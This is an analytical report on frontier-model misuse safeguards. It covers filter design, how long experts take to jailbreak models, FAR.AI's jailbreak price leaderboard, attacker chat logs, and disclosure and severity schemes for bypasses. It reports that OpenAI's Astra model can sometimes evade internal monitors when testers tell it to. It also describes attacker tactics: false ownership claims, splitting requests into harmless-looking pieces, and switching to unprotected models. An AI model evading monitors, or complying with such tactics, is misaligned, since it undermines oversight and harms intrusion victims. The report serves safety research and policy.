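| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
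| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, studying for a security certificate | Allow |

Defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, but Anthropic judged that attackers gain far more from them.

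For high-risk dual-use requests, whether the work is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. A professional security tester and an attacker can send the same request, so no improvement in analyzing the text of requests will distinguish them, and identity checks are needed instead.

Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it and low-risk if they could. The right boundary between these categories therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, even if Fable 5 doesn't change. The boundary is also hard to apply to a request, since it is often unclear how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. A wide margin is one way to cope with this, but it hinders people doing routine security work.

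### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Harmful requests are probably a tiny share of the traffic to a popular model, so most of what even a very accurate filter blocks is harmless. Suppose 10 million people each send one request in a day, and 100 of them are attackers. The filter catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. It stops 95 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, or roughly 105 honest users for every attacker. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever attackers are rare.

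In general, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate. Here p is 0.00001, s is 0.95 and f is 0.001, which gives 0.9%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

If the provider widens the safety margin so that the filter catches 99% of harmful requests but blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, it stops four more attackers and about 40,000 more honest users. Whether stopping one more attacker justifies blocking 10,000 honest users depends on what the attacker might do and how much a block harms everyone else. If the attacker might start an epidemic, it may well be justified. Switching users to a weaker model also reduces the harm, because most honest users still get a decent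 answer, though biologists who need the stronger model for their research are affected much more.

The example gives each person only one request. If an honest user sends 1,000 requests over a month, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about one block. An attacker who sends 100 harmful requests can expect 95 blocks. A provider can therefore distinguish the two far better by counting blocks per account than by looking at any single request. This calculation assumes that false positives are spread evenly across honest users, but they aren't. Someone who repairs security flaws for a living may trigger the filter every day and so look more like the attacker than like other honest users.

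### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's safeguards have similar parts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the models it released in July, describes a filter that reads the model's activations in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. The user sees nothing further until the check is complete, which partly solves the timing problem. OpenAI has to train this filter separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

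OpenAI also runs a fast filter on every conversation to detect text about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If the filter flags the text, a model trained to reason about safety compares it with a written classification of threats and blocks what counts as high-risk. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's checks mainly for the subject. A subject is probably easier to recognise than an intention, but filtering by subject sends more legitimate work to the second stage, which takes more compute.

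In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases, including some from real traffic, the two stages caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. In cybersecurity, checking prompts alone caught 74.9% and checking answers alone caught 79.8%. If those checks covered the same cases and failed independently, they would together have missed only about 5% (0.251 × 0.202). They missed 19.4%, barely less than the 20.2% missed by checking answers alone, so the two checks seem to fail on largely the same cases. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from the filters to make their errors differ.

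Blocking layers can sharply reduce a jailbreak's success. OpenAI's automated red-teaming produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that left the model's abilities almost intact. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. Before OpenAI made any repairs aimed at this attack, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% with the safeguards on.

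The company says its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate, and users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, kept these layers but made their settings stricter. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

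Astra also has a monitor for harmful actions that no user asked for. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation. Because it runs while the model works, harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to.

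OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that it can apply to accounts it considers risky. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help the model normally gives. For these accounts, the monitoring systems also take in more context, so they can catch abuse that a shorter extract would miss. If an account crosses a set level of risk, an automated system reviews it in more depth, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI may then invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict what the account can do, or suspend or ban it.

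Account enforcement relies on evidence from repeated blocks, but honest security workers accumulate them too. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, many people may share one account. The business can attach an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest. Attackers can also divide a project among several accounts so that none looks especially risky, or take over the account of someone OpenAI already trusts.

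## How long safeguards hold when experts test them

UK AISI has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, and it measures their safeguards partly by how long its experts take to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two unnamed models that came out six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer requests about misusing biology. They needed 10 minutes for the older model and over 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

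The two times measure rather different things, because the experts used an already public attack on the older model but had to invent one for the newer model. A developer can therefore increase the time needed to break its model from minutes to hours by fixing known vulnerabilities, at least until someone publishes the new attack.

Each model's time is also a single measurement. If the experts have the same chance of success in every hour they work, one search that took 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. Under the same assumption, two equally strong models would produce at least a fortyfold gap about 5% of the time. So the newer model was very probably harder to break, but the figure of 40 is rough.

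The comparison counts how often the model complied, without checking whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. But UK AISI says its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. By late 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Davies, whose team did this work, called hours of effort a "pretty rough metric" and said that whenever defenders improved, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks.

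### The swing in 2026

By January 2026, about 1,700 hours of attempts in Anthropic's bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of its newest filters. CNAS describes this as the first time Anthropic's method had allowed no universal jailbreaks. In February, UK AISI published a fully automated attack that defeated Anthropic's filters. In a separate, earlier test, over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one full success against those filters.

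In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was carrying out long tasks as an agent. The Fable 5 jailbreak followed in June and took UK AISI hours for single exchanges and days for longer work.

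GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in July. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours, and that the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike a real attacker, however, the testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, its filters' verdicts in real time, and the written reasoning of the model that decides what to block. An outsider would have to infer all of this from blocked requests, so finding the same jailbreaks would probably take much longer.

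The evidence for a sharp reversal is weaker than the order of events suggests, although CNAS sees the February attack as the start of a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. The January attackers were bounty hunters asking about weapons of mass destruction, while a specialist government team tested GPT-5.5 and Sol on cybersecurity, which developers usually defend less well. CNAS doesn't report which methods UK AISI used on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, so it is unclear how much the new attack contributed. Six hours is also close to the seven that UK AISI needed in 2025. Davies reported about 10 minutes for subjects other than biology on an earlier model, so six hours for cybersecurity may even be an improvement.

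The February attack makes expert hours a worse measure, because a computer can now do much of the searching while the expert does something else. Computing costs and the number of requests sent will matter more for such attacks.

### What counts as universal

Anthropic has said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. That statement and UK AISI's result can both be true, because the Fable 5 jailbreak may not have been universal. CNAS calls the GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but calls the Fable 5 one only a jailbreak, and doesn't say how many kinds of request it worked on. A technique might work throughout a long cybersecurity task and fail on everything else.

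Testers also set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Anthropic's bounty asked for a technique that worked on all eight questions. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a single subject. The best bypass in the January bounty worked on at least six of the eight questions, or 75%, so a tester using FAR.AI's threshold might have reported one universal jailbreak instead of none. A company can truthfully report no universal jailbreak even when someone has a bypass that is good enough for one criminal project.

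### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it tested four leading models in June and July 2026: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers split known jailbreaks into 67 component techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined these into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

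Testing every attack in full would have cost too much, so the researchers worked in stages. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects. If an attack worked on at least half of a subject's requests, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tried it on the full set of 72. The 75% threshold applied to this last stage.

The attacker in these tests could send prepared messages and follow-ups but could not adapt them to the model's answers. That excludes some of the strongest known methods, including the one UK AISI published in February. FAR.AI left them out because they cost much more to run, and because it wanted a minimum standard that every developer could meet with defences already in use elsewhere.

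Expertise made attacks succeed far more often on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one subject, and 18 (about 2%) were for Gemini. Of the 500 that the red-teamer designed, 385 (77%) worked on Grok and 231 (about 46%) on Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on Fable 5, Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

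FAR.AI's headline figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are the average cost of each universal jailbreak that the random search found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of these may be variations on the same idea. The researchers therefore made a second estimate, corrected for near-duplicates, of the cost to an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time, drops the weak ones early, and stops after confirming one that works.

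| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

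Individual prices depend on the measure used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the price of a cybersecurity jailbreak for Grok at $24, against $206 in the table. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions, so it is more reliable than any particular price. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to build an equivalent or search for jailbreaks by hand.

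Even the two weaker models seem well defended in biology, but the grading may explain some of that. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. On 600 answers that people also graded, the automated graders counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes, but they missed about 24% of the real successes overall and a third of the real successes in biology. If they always missed a third, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The real effect is probably smaller, since complete answers should be easier to recognise than partial ones. Ten attacks did pass the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version of Grok.

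Grok 4.5 closed all ten of those holes in biology. But in the other four subjects it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and the random search found more of them overall. A buyer who knew only that the new version was safer in biology might have wrongly assumed it was safer in the other subjects too.

### Why "none found" is a lower bound

The entries of "over $14,200" mean that FAR.AI found nothing and worked out how much searching would be needed if a universal jailbreak existed. The reasoning starts from a simple rule. If a share q of all possible attacks works, the chance that n random ones all fail is

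(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−qn),

which falls to 5% when qn is about 3. After n failures in a row, one can therefore be 95% confident that q is below 3/n.

For 1,000 random attacks, this gives a limit of 0.3%. But FAR.AI's 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. So hundreds of thousands of combinations could still work against Fable 5 or Sol, though many would be near-copies of one another. The expert's 500 failed attacks suggest that the real number is much lower, but they were not a random sample, so the rule can't be used to estimate how much lower.

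The same rule applies to the January bounty. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, so finding one would take at least about 580 hours on average. This estimate holds only for people with the participants' skills and methods, and only if their chance of success stayed the same throughout.

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that such a limit is little guide to other methods. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in Sol before its launch on 9 July. OpenAI had worked to block the specific ones reported by then, but UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week after launch and found none. On 3 August, five days after FAR.AI announced the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported the universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard. The results are consistent because the leaderboard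 tried a fixed set of attacks, and FAR.AI states that passing does not make a model secure.

People can also find universal jailbreaks without a determined search. *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal* describes one that a researcher came across while working on ways to monitor models for scheming. It combined techniques that others had already published. Since the researcher wasn't looking for a jailbreak, nobody would have recorded how many hours it took to find.

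A null result also depends on how long testers had to look. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before release and now sometimes have as little as five days. Not all testing periods are that short, since OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month with Sol. If a typical jailbreak takes a team 40 working hours to find, a five-day test will often miss it, and the model's safeguards may look stronger than those of a predecessor tested for longer.

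### Differences between providers and subjects

The time UK AISI needs to get past a model's safeguards varies widely, even among models from the same period. Davies gave examples of about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and five hours for another's. On a single model, his team needed about five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. This helps explain why a company can publish strong test results on the same day that screenshots of its model misbehaving appear on social media. The screenshots often come from subjects that the strongest safeguards don't cover.

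Some of this unevenness is deliberate. A filter trained to recognise biological weapons does not block requests about fraud. Developers can also block requests more strictly on subjects with few harmless uses, because this inconveniences fewer honest users. But UK AISI found that even within a protected subject, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

UK AISI found only a weak tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better. Its data came from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3), so differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the differences in resistance.

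A science test is a crude measure of ability, and the competition tested agents rather than biology filters, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the times above. But the Grok results are consistent with it, since a newer version was no harder to break in four of five subjects. Greater ability can even help an attacker if the model can decode a disguised request that a smaller filter can't.

UK AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort that developers put into building and testing defences. FAR.AI agrees, and notes that the best safeguards in its test followed more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither organisation has measured that effort, so their explanation is untested. It does fit the differences within single models, which general ability can't explain. It would also mean that safeguards won't improve just because models become more capable.

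### Claims in the first days after a launch

People often claim to have bypassed a new model's safeguards almost as soon as it is released. SC Media reported that at least three groups said they had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5 within a day of its release in August 2025, although the model had undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. The groups said they had obtained detailed instructions for explosive devices. One group's device was a Molotov cocktail, a much easier test than the weapons questions in Anthropic's bounty, and a single answer doesn't show that a technique works across many requests. The claims are plausible because UK AISI had also found jailbreaks in GPT-5 while working with OpenAI, but those separate findings don't confirm the groups' reports.

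Fable 5 drew a similar claim one day after its release, when a Russian-language user of a criminal forum said they had extracted and bypassed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model. The security company ZeroFox recorded the claim in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) but did not report that anyone had confirmed it. Even if the claim is true, the separate filters on requests and answers might still have worked. The two bypasses from that week with better evidence, UK AISI's and Amazon's, did not come from public boasts, so a count of forum posts would have missed both.

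### Models released since September

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes mainly from OpenAI, which says the model resists jailbreaks much better than Sol, including over long tasks. The company retried jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports safer answers to difficult requests from real users and human red-teamers, with fewer needless refusals.

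Retesting old jailbreaks can confirm that earlier repairs still work, but it can't show how long Astra would resist a new attack. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks doesn't show this either, because an attacker may need only one of the remaining 8.5%, and the time needed to find it depends on how easy those are to devise. Comparing Astra with the earlier models would require outside experts to attack it under similar conditions and report how long they took.

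### What expert hours say about ordinary criminals

UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable jailbreak. That is surely right for the hardest targets, but evidence from real attackers suggests that most attackers never need a jailbreak of that kind.

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs and other files that attackers had accidentally left exposed. Many came from people using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Often the attacker claimed to own the target or to have permission to test it, and the model went ahead. Other attackers made no such claim but avoided refusals because each request looked harmless on its own.

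These people mostly wanted help with work that also has legitimate uses, such as scanning for flaws or testing passwords. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026) that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models also have to support people who do such work for a living. The expert tests focus on requests that almost nobody should be making, which is where developers put their strongest filters. Seven hours of resistance to a biological weapons jailbreak is therefore very weak evidence of how long a model will resist someone who wants to steal passwords.

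Attackers who got past the safeguards still depended on their own skill. One man who understood little about programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and he appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use with it. The model began to refuse only after it had delivered the basic tool, which he then struggled to get working properly. A more capable operator used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. According to Axios, the system scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54 of them. In a third operation, a model made about 1.9 million password guesses without a successful login.

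The most skilled group built a system of many specialised agents that could run an intrusion from start to finish without supervision. Talos found that it had broken into several organisations, mainly in South-East Asia, with little or no sign that the models resisted. Expertise helps people get past safeguards, as FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini show, and Talos's findings suggest that it also determines what they can do with the answers. UK AISI's hours measure only the time needed to get past safeguards.

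Refusals sometimes held. Models asked several would-be bug hunters for proof of permission, and one declined to attack a live website without written authorisation. But the same model accepted a short claim of ownership in other conversations. The logs don't measure how often safeguards work in general, because Talos saw only attackers who were careless enough to expose their files. People who gave up after a first refusal may have left few traces, and the most careful criminals probably left none. The logs also cover various tools and models, so they don't measure the strongest safeguards available in August.

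Attackers can also switch models, which tests of a single model don't measure. One Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help him break into apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it kept refusing, he switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. For a task that many models can do, safeguards delay a criminal only for as long as it takes to get past the least protected one. The time experts need to get past the best-protected model matters only for tasks that less protected models can't yet do.

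## How bypasses are reported and graded

A provider can't fix a bypass it doesn't know about. Testers such as UK AISI and FAR.AI have contacts at the companies whose models they attack. Anyone else who finds a jailbreak has to work out where to report it, whether the company accepts such reports and what it demands in return.

### From the finder to the team that can fix it

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or couldn't tell which one applied to a given flaw. Developers often have two or three e-mail addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

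The forms for reporting flaws range from 7 to 53 fields and use different categories. Because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, someone who wants to alert them all has to fill in several forms. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Anyone who gives up after the first form leaves the other companies uninformed.

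The company then has to reproduce the problem, which *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) says was hard for Google. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and closely related versions behave differently, so even a clear video of the fault was sometimes not enough. When an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the fault is rare. If it appears once in a hundred tries, they need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If it appears half the time, five are enough. Most reporting forms make this harder because they record only the model's name, and not its exact version or whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

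Even a confirmed report of a bypass may not get a prompt response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they had to approach people they knew to get findings to the right teams. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

### What five developers accept

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for the weaknesses they report. Most AI bounties cover conventional security faults, such as a way into another user's account, and exclude jailbreaks. The table shows where researchers can report a jailbreak at each of five developers.

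| Channel | Scope | Who may submit | Secrecy | Who judges severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers even fixed jailbreaks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Fable 5 cybersecurity jailbreaks, unpaid | Anyone | No agreement, but the finder coordinates the timing of publication | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and messages | OpenAI |
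| Google, feedback inside its products | Harmful answers, unpaid | Any user | No agreement | Google, with no feedback to the finder |
| xAI, e-mail address | Jailbreaks and other model faults, unpaid | Anyone | None known | xAI |
| Meta, feedback form | Risky answers from its Llama models | Anyone | None known | Meta |

The biology bounties pay best and have the strictest terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted researchers free access to a model with the company's current filters and a set of harmful questions to try on it. Anthropic pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate, by its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The secrecy terms in the table come from the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

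In March, OpenAI also opened a public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly covers AI agents that outsiders can hijack or that take harmful actions, and it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the programme had rewarded only six reports, and recent payments averaged $250. So few rewards could mean that the products are sound, few people look for problems, or OpenAI grades strictly. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which.

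Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks on its AI products that change a victim's account or data, but jailbreaks are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants users to report jailbreaks through the product itself. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. The thumbs-down brought no acknowledgement, and neither route had a place to describe the method that produced the answer.

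xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, sends jailbreak reports to a separate safety address instead of its paid bounty. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page states that the company takes every report seriously. Staff may have acted on the report without telling him. But FAR.AI still found Grok 4.5 cheap to jailbreak the following summer, so any repair had not made the model hard to break.

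Meta's bug bounty accepts reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, and Meta has a separate form for reporting risky answers from Llama. The bounty terms promise not to sue researchers who report a security issue, but only if Meta decides "in its sole discretion" that they complied with every term. This protection matters because testing for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's usage rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks when the security programme excludes them.

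### The case against secrecy and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the secrecy agreements never expire. In ordinary software security, a researcher keeps quiet for a few months while the company repairs the flaw, and can meanwhile warn others who are affected. Someone who reports a biology jailbreak to Anthropic may need permission to discuss it even after the fix. It is also unclear whether participants may tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who won't accept these terms have no safe way to report a biology jailbreak, and many jailbreakers post their findings on X.

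Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports themselves. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstood attack, so accepting a report of a universal jailbreak hurts their publicity. Legal liability may also tempt them to downplay reports, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Most of the grading rules are private, so a researcher whose report is rejected can't check whether the decision was fair.

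Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose fairly modest changes. Researchers would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers would publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want bounties to run all year, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology programmes now do.

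The secrecy terms are public, and they are as broad as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say. There is much less evidence that they keep good researchers away, mostly complaints on the forum Hacker News. Anthropic itself has published how many serious bypasses its bounties turned up, including those that exposed weaknesses in its older filters. But the company decides what to publish and when, and participants can't contradict it.

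### The developers' reasons

All sides accept that publishing a working bypass can be dangerous. Anyone can use it to collect harmful information until the developer fixes it, and if it works on several companies' models, one company's fix leaves the others exposed. Since patches often miss close variants, a detailed description can help attackers even after the fix. These risks are a good reason to withhold the prompt, but a poor reason to hide that a jailbreak existed or how long the repair took.

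Anthropic also limited submissions to invited participants so that it could answer them promptly, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). An open channel would bring in more bypasses, but the same staff would also have to sort through more duplicates and weak reports.

Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons in 2024. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be impossible. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, added that feedback inside the product records the model version and context that Google's teams need for "long-term,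 model-wide safety training". An older version of OpenAI's bounty rules, hosted by the company Bugcrowd, similarly described model safety issues as unsuitable for a bounty because they aren't discrete bugs that staff can fix directly.

Google's first reason is weak when the worry is misuse, because a user who wants help with a weapon needs only their own session. Duplicates are a real problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI have made it manageable by paying only for techniques that work on a fixed set of questions. On long-term work, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 partly supports them, but it dealt with only one technique. Google is probably right that removing the underlying weakness takes years, but a developer can block a reported technique and reply to the person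 who reported it without waiting for that.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic published a draft severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which is meant to let developers and governments describe a bypass in the same terms. In late June, CNAS had already proposed its own four axes for the US government to use. The two proposals overlap a good deal.

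| Anthropic's axis | What raises the score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker further beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the output is |
| Breadth | The technique works on more targets and types of attack | Universality: how many requests and subjects it works on |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | Diffusion, in part |
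| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

On Anthropic's scale, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain only if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works. If capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns level 0, even if the jailbreak is public and very easy to use.

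The calculated level is a minimum. A grader may raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is severe enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no repair is possible soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unrepaired problems. A developer can still keep the calculated level low by giving low scores on the four axes, so the rule only partly answers the complaint about self-grading.

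Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, logging software that many online services used when the flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and a grader might have raised the level further because the flaw was so serious. If someone jailbroke a model today and it found Log4Shell in the same code, the level would be 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing. The rule against lowering a score presumably applies within a single assessment, since a later one can come out lower.

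Google (2023) applied a similar principle earlier. Its AI bounty rules excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools, such as finding a flaw that public software could find.

A level of 0 describes what a jailbreak produced in a test and may be a poor guide to what else it could produce. If a researcher tries a technique only on well-known flaws, it will score 0 even if it would also find unknown ones. The evidence about the Fable 5 bypass had this gap, and the bypass would probably have scored 0 on the results Anthropic published. The scale might not have settled the argument with the government, but both sides would have seen which test was missing. If the baseline includes rival models that are easy to jailbreak, one developer's weak safeguards also lower the severity scores of everyone else's bypasses.

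A technique scores zero on discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense as an estimate of risk, but the developer can't know whether an attacker has found the same technique and kept quiet. Publishing a technique also raises its official severity, which gives developers one more reason to prefer that researchers not publish.

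CNAS's proposal has a fourth axis, depth, which Anthropic's scale lacks. It records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts as an agent. Depth would distinguish UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 from the later version that worked on longer tasks. CNAS doesn't give a formula for combining its axes, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree on the overall severity. But it would have CAISI and the NSA make the assessment, and this addresses the problem of self-grading more directly than any formula could. Its axes also apply to biology and other subjects, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity.

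### Borrowing from software security

Software companies and researchers argued for years over who may publish a flaw and when. They compromised on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to repair it, and the finder then publishes. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral body can tell them all, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988.

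UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* sets out how the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would adapt this to AI. They drew partly on UK AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents, Professional Security reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advise developers to define clearly what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and give each report a unique identifier so that staff can track and reproduce it. They warned that sorting reports could be costly and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used, and how public such programmes should be.

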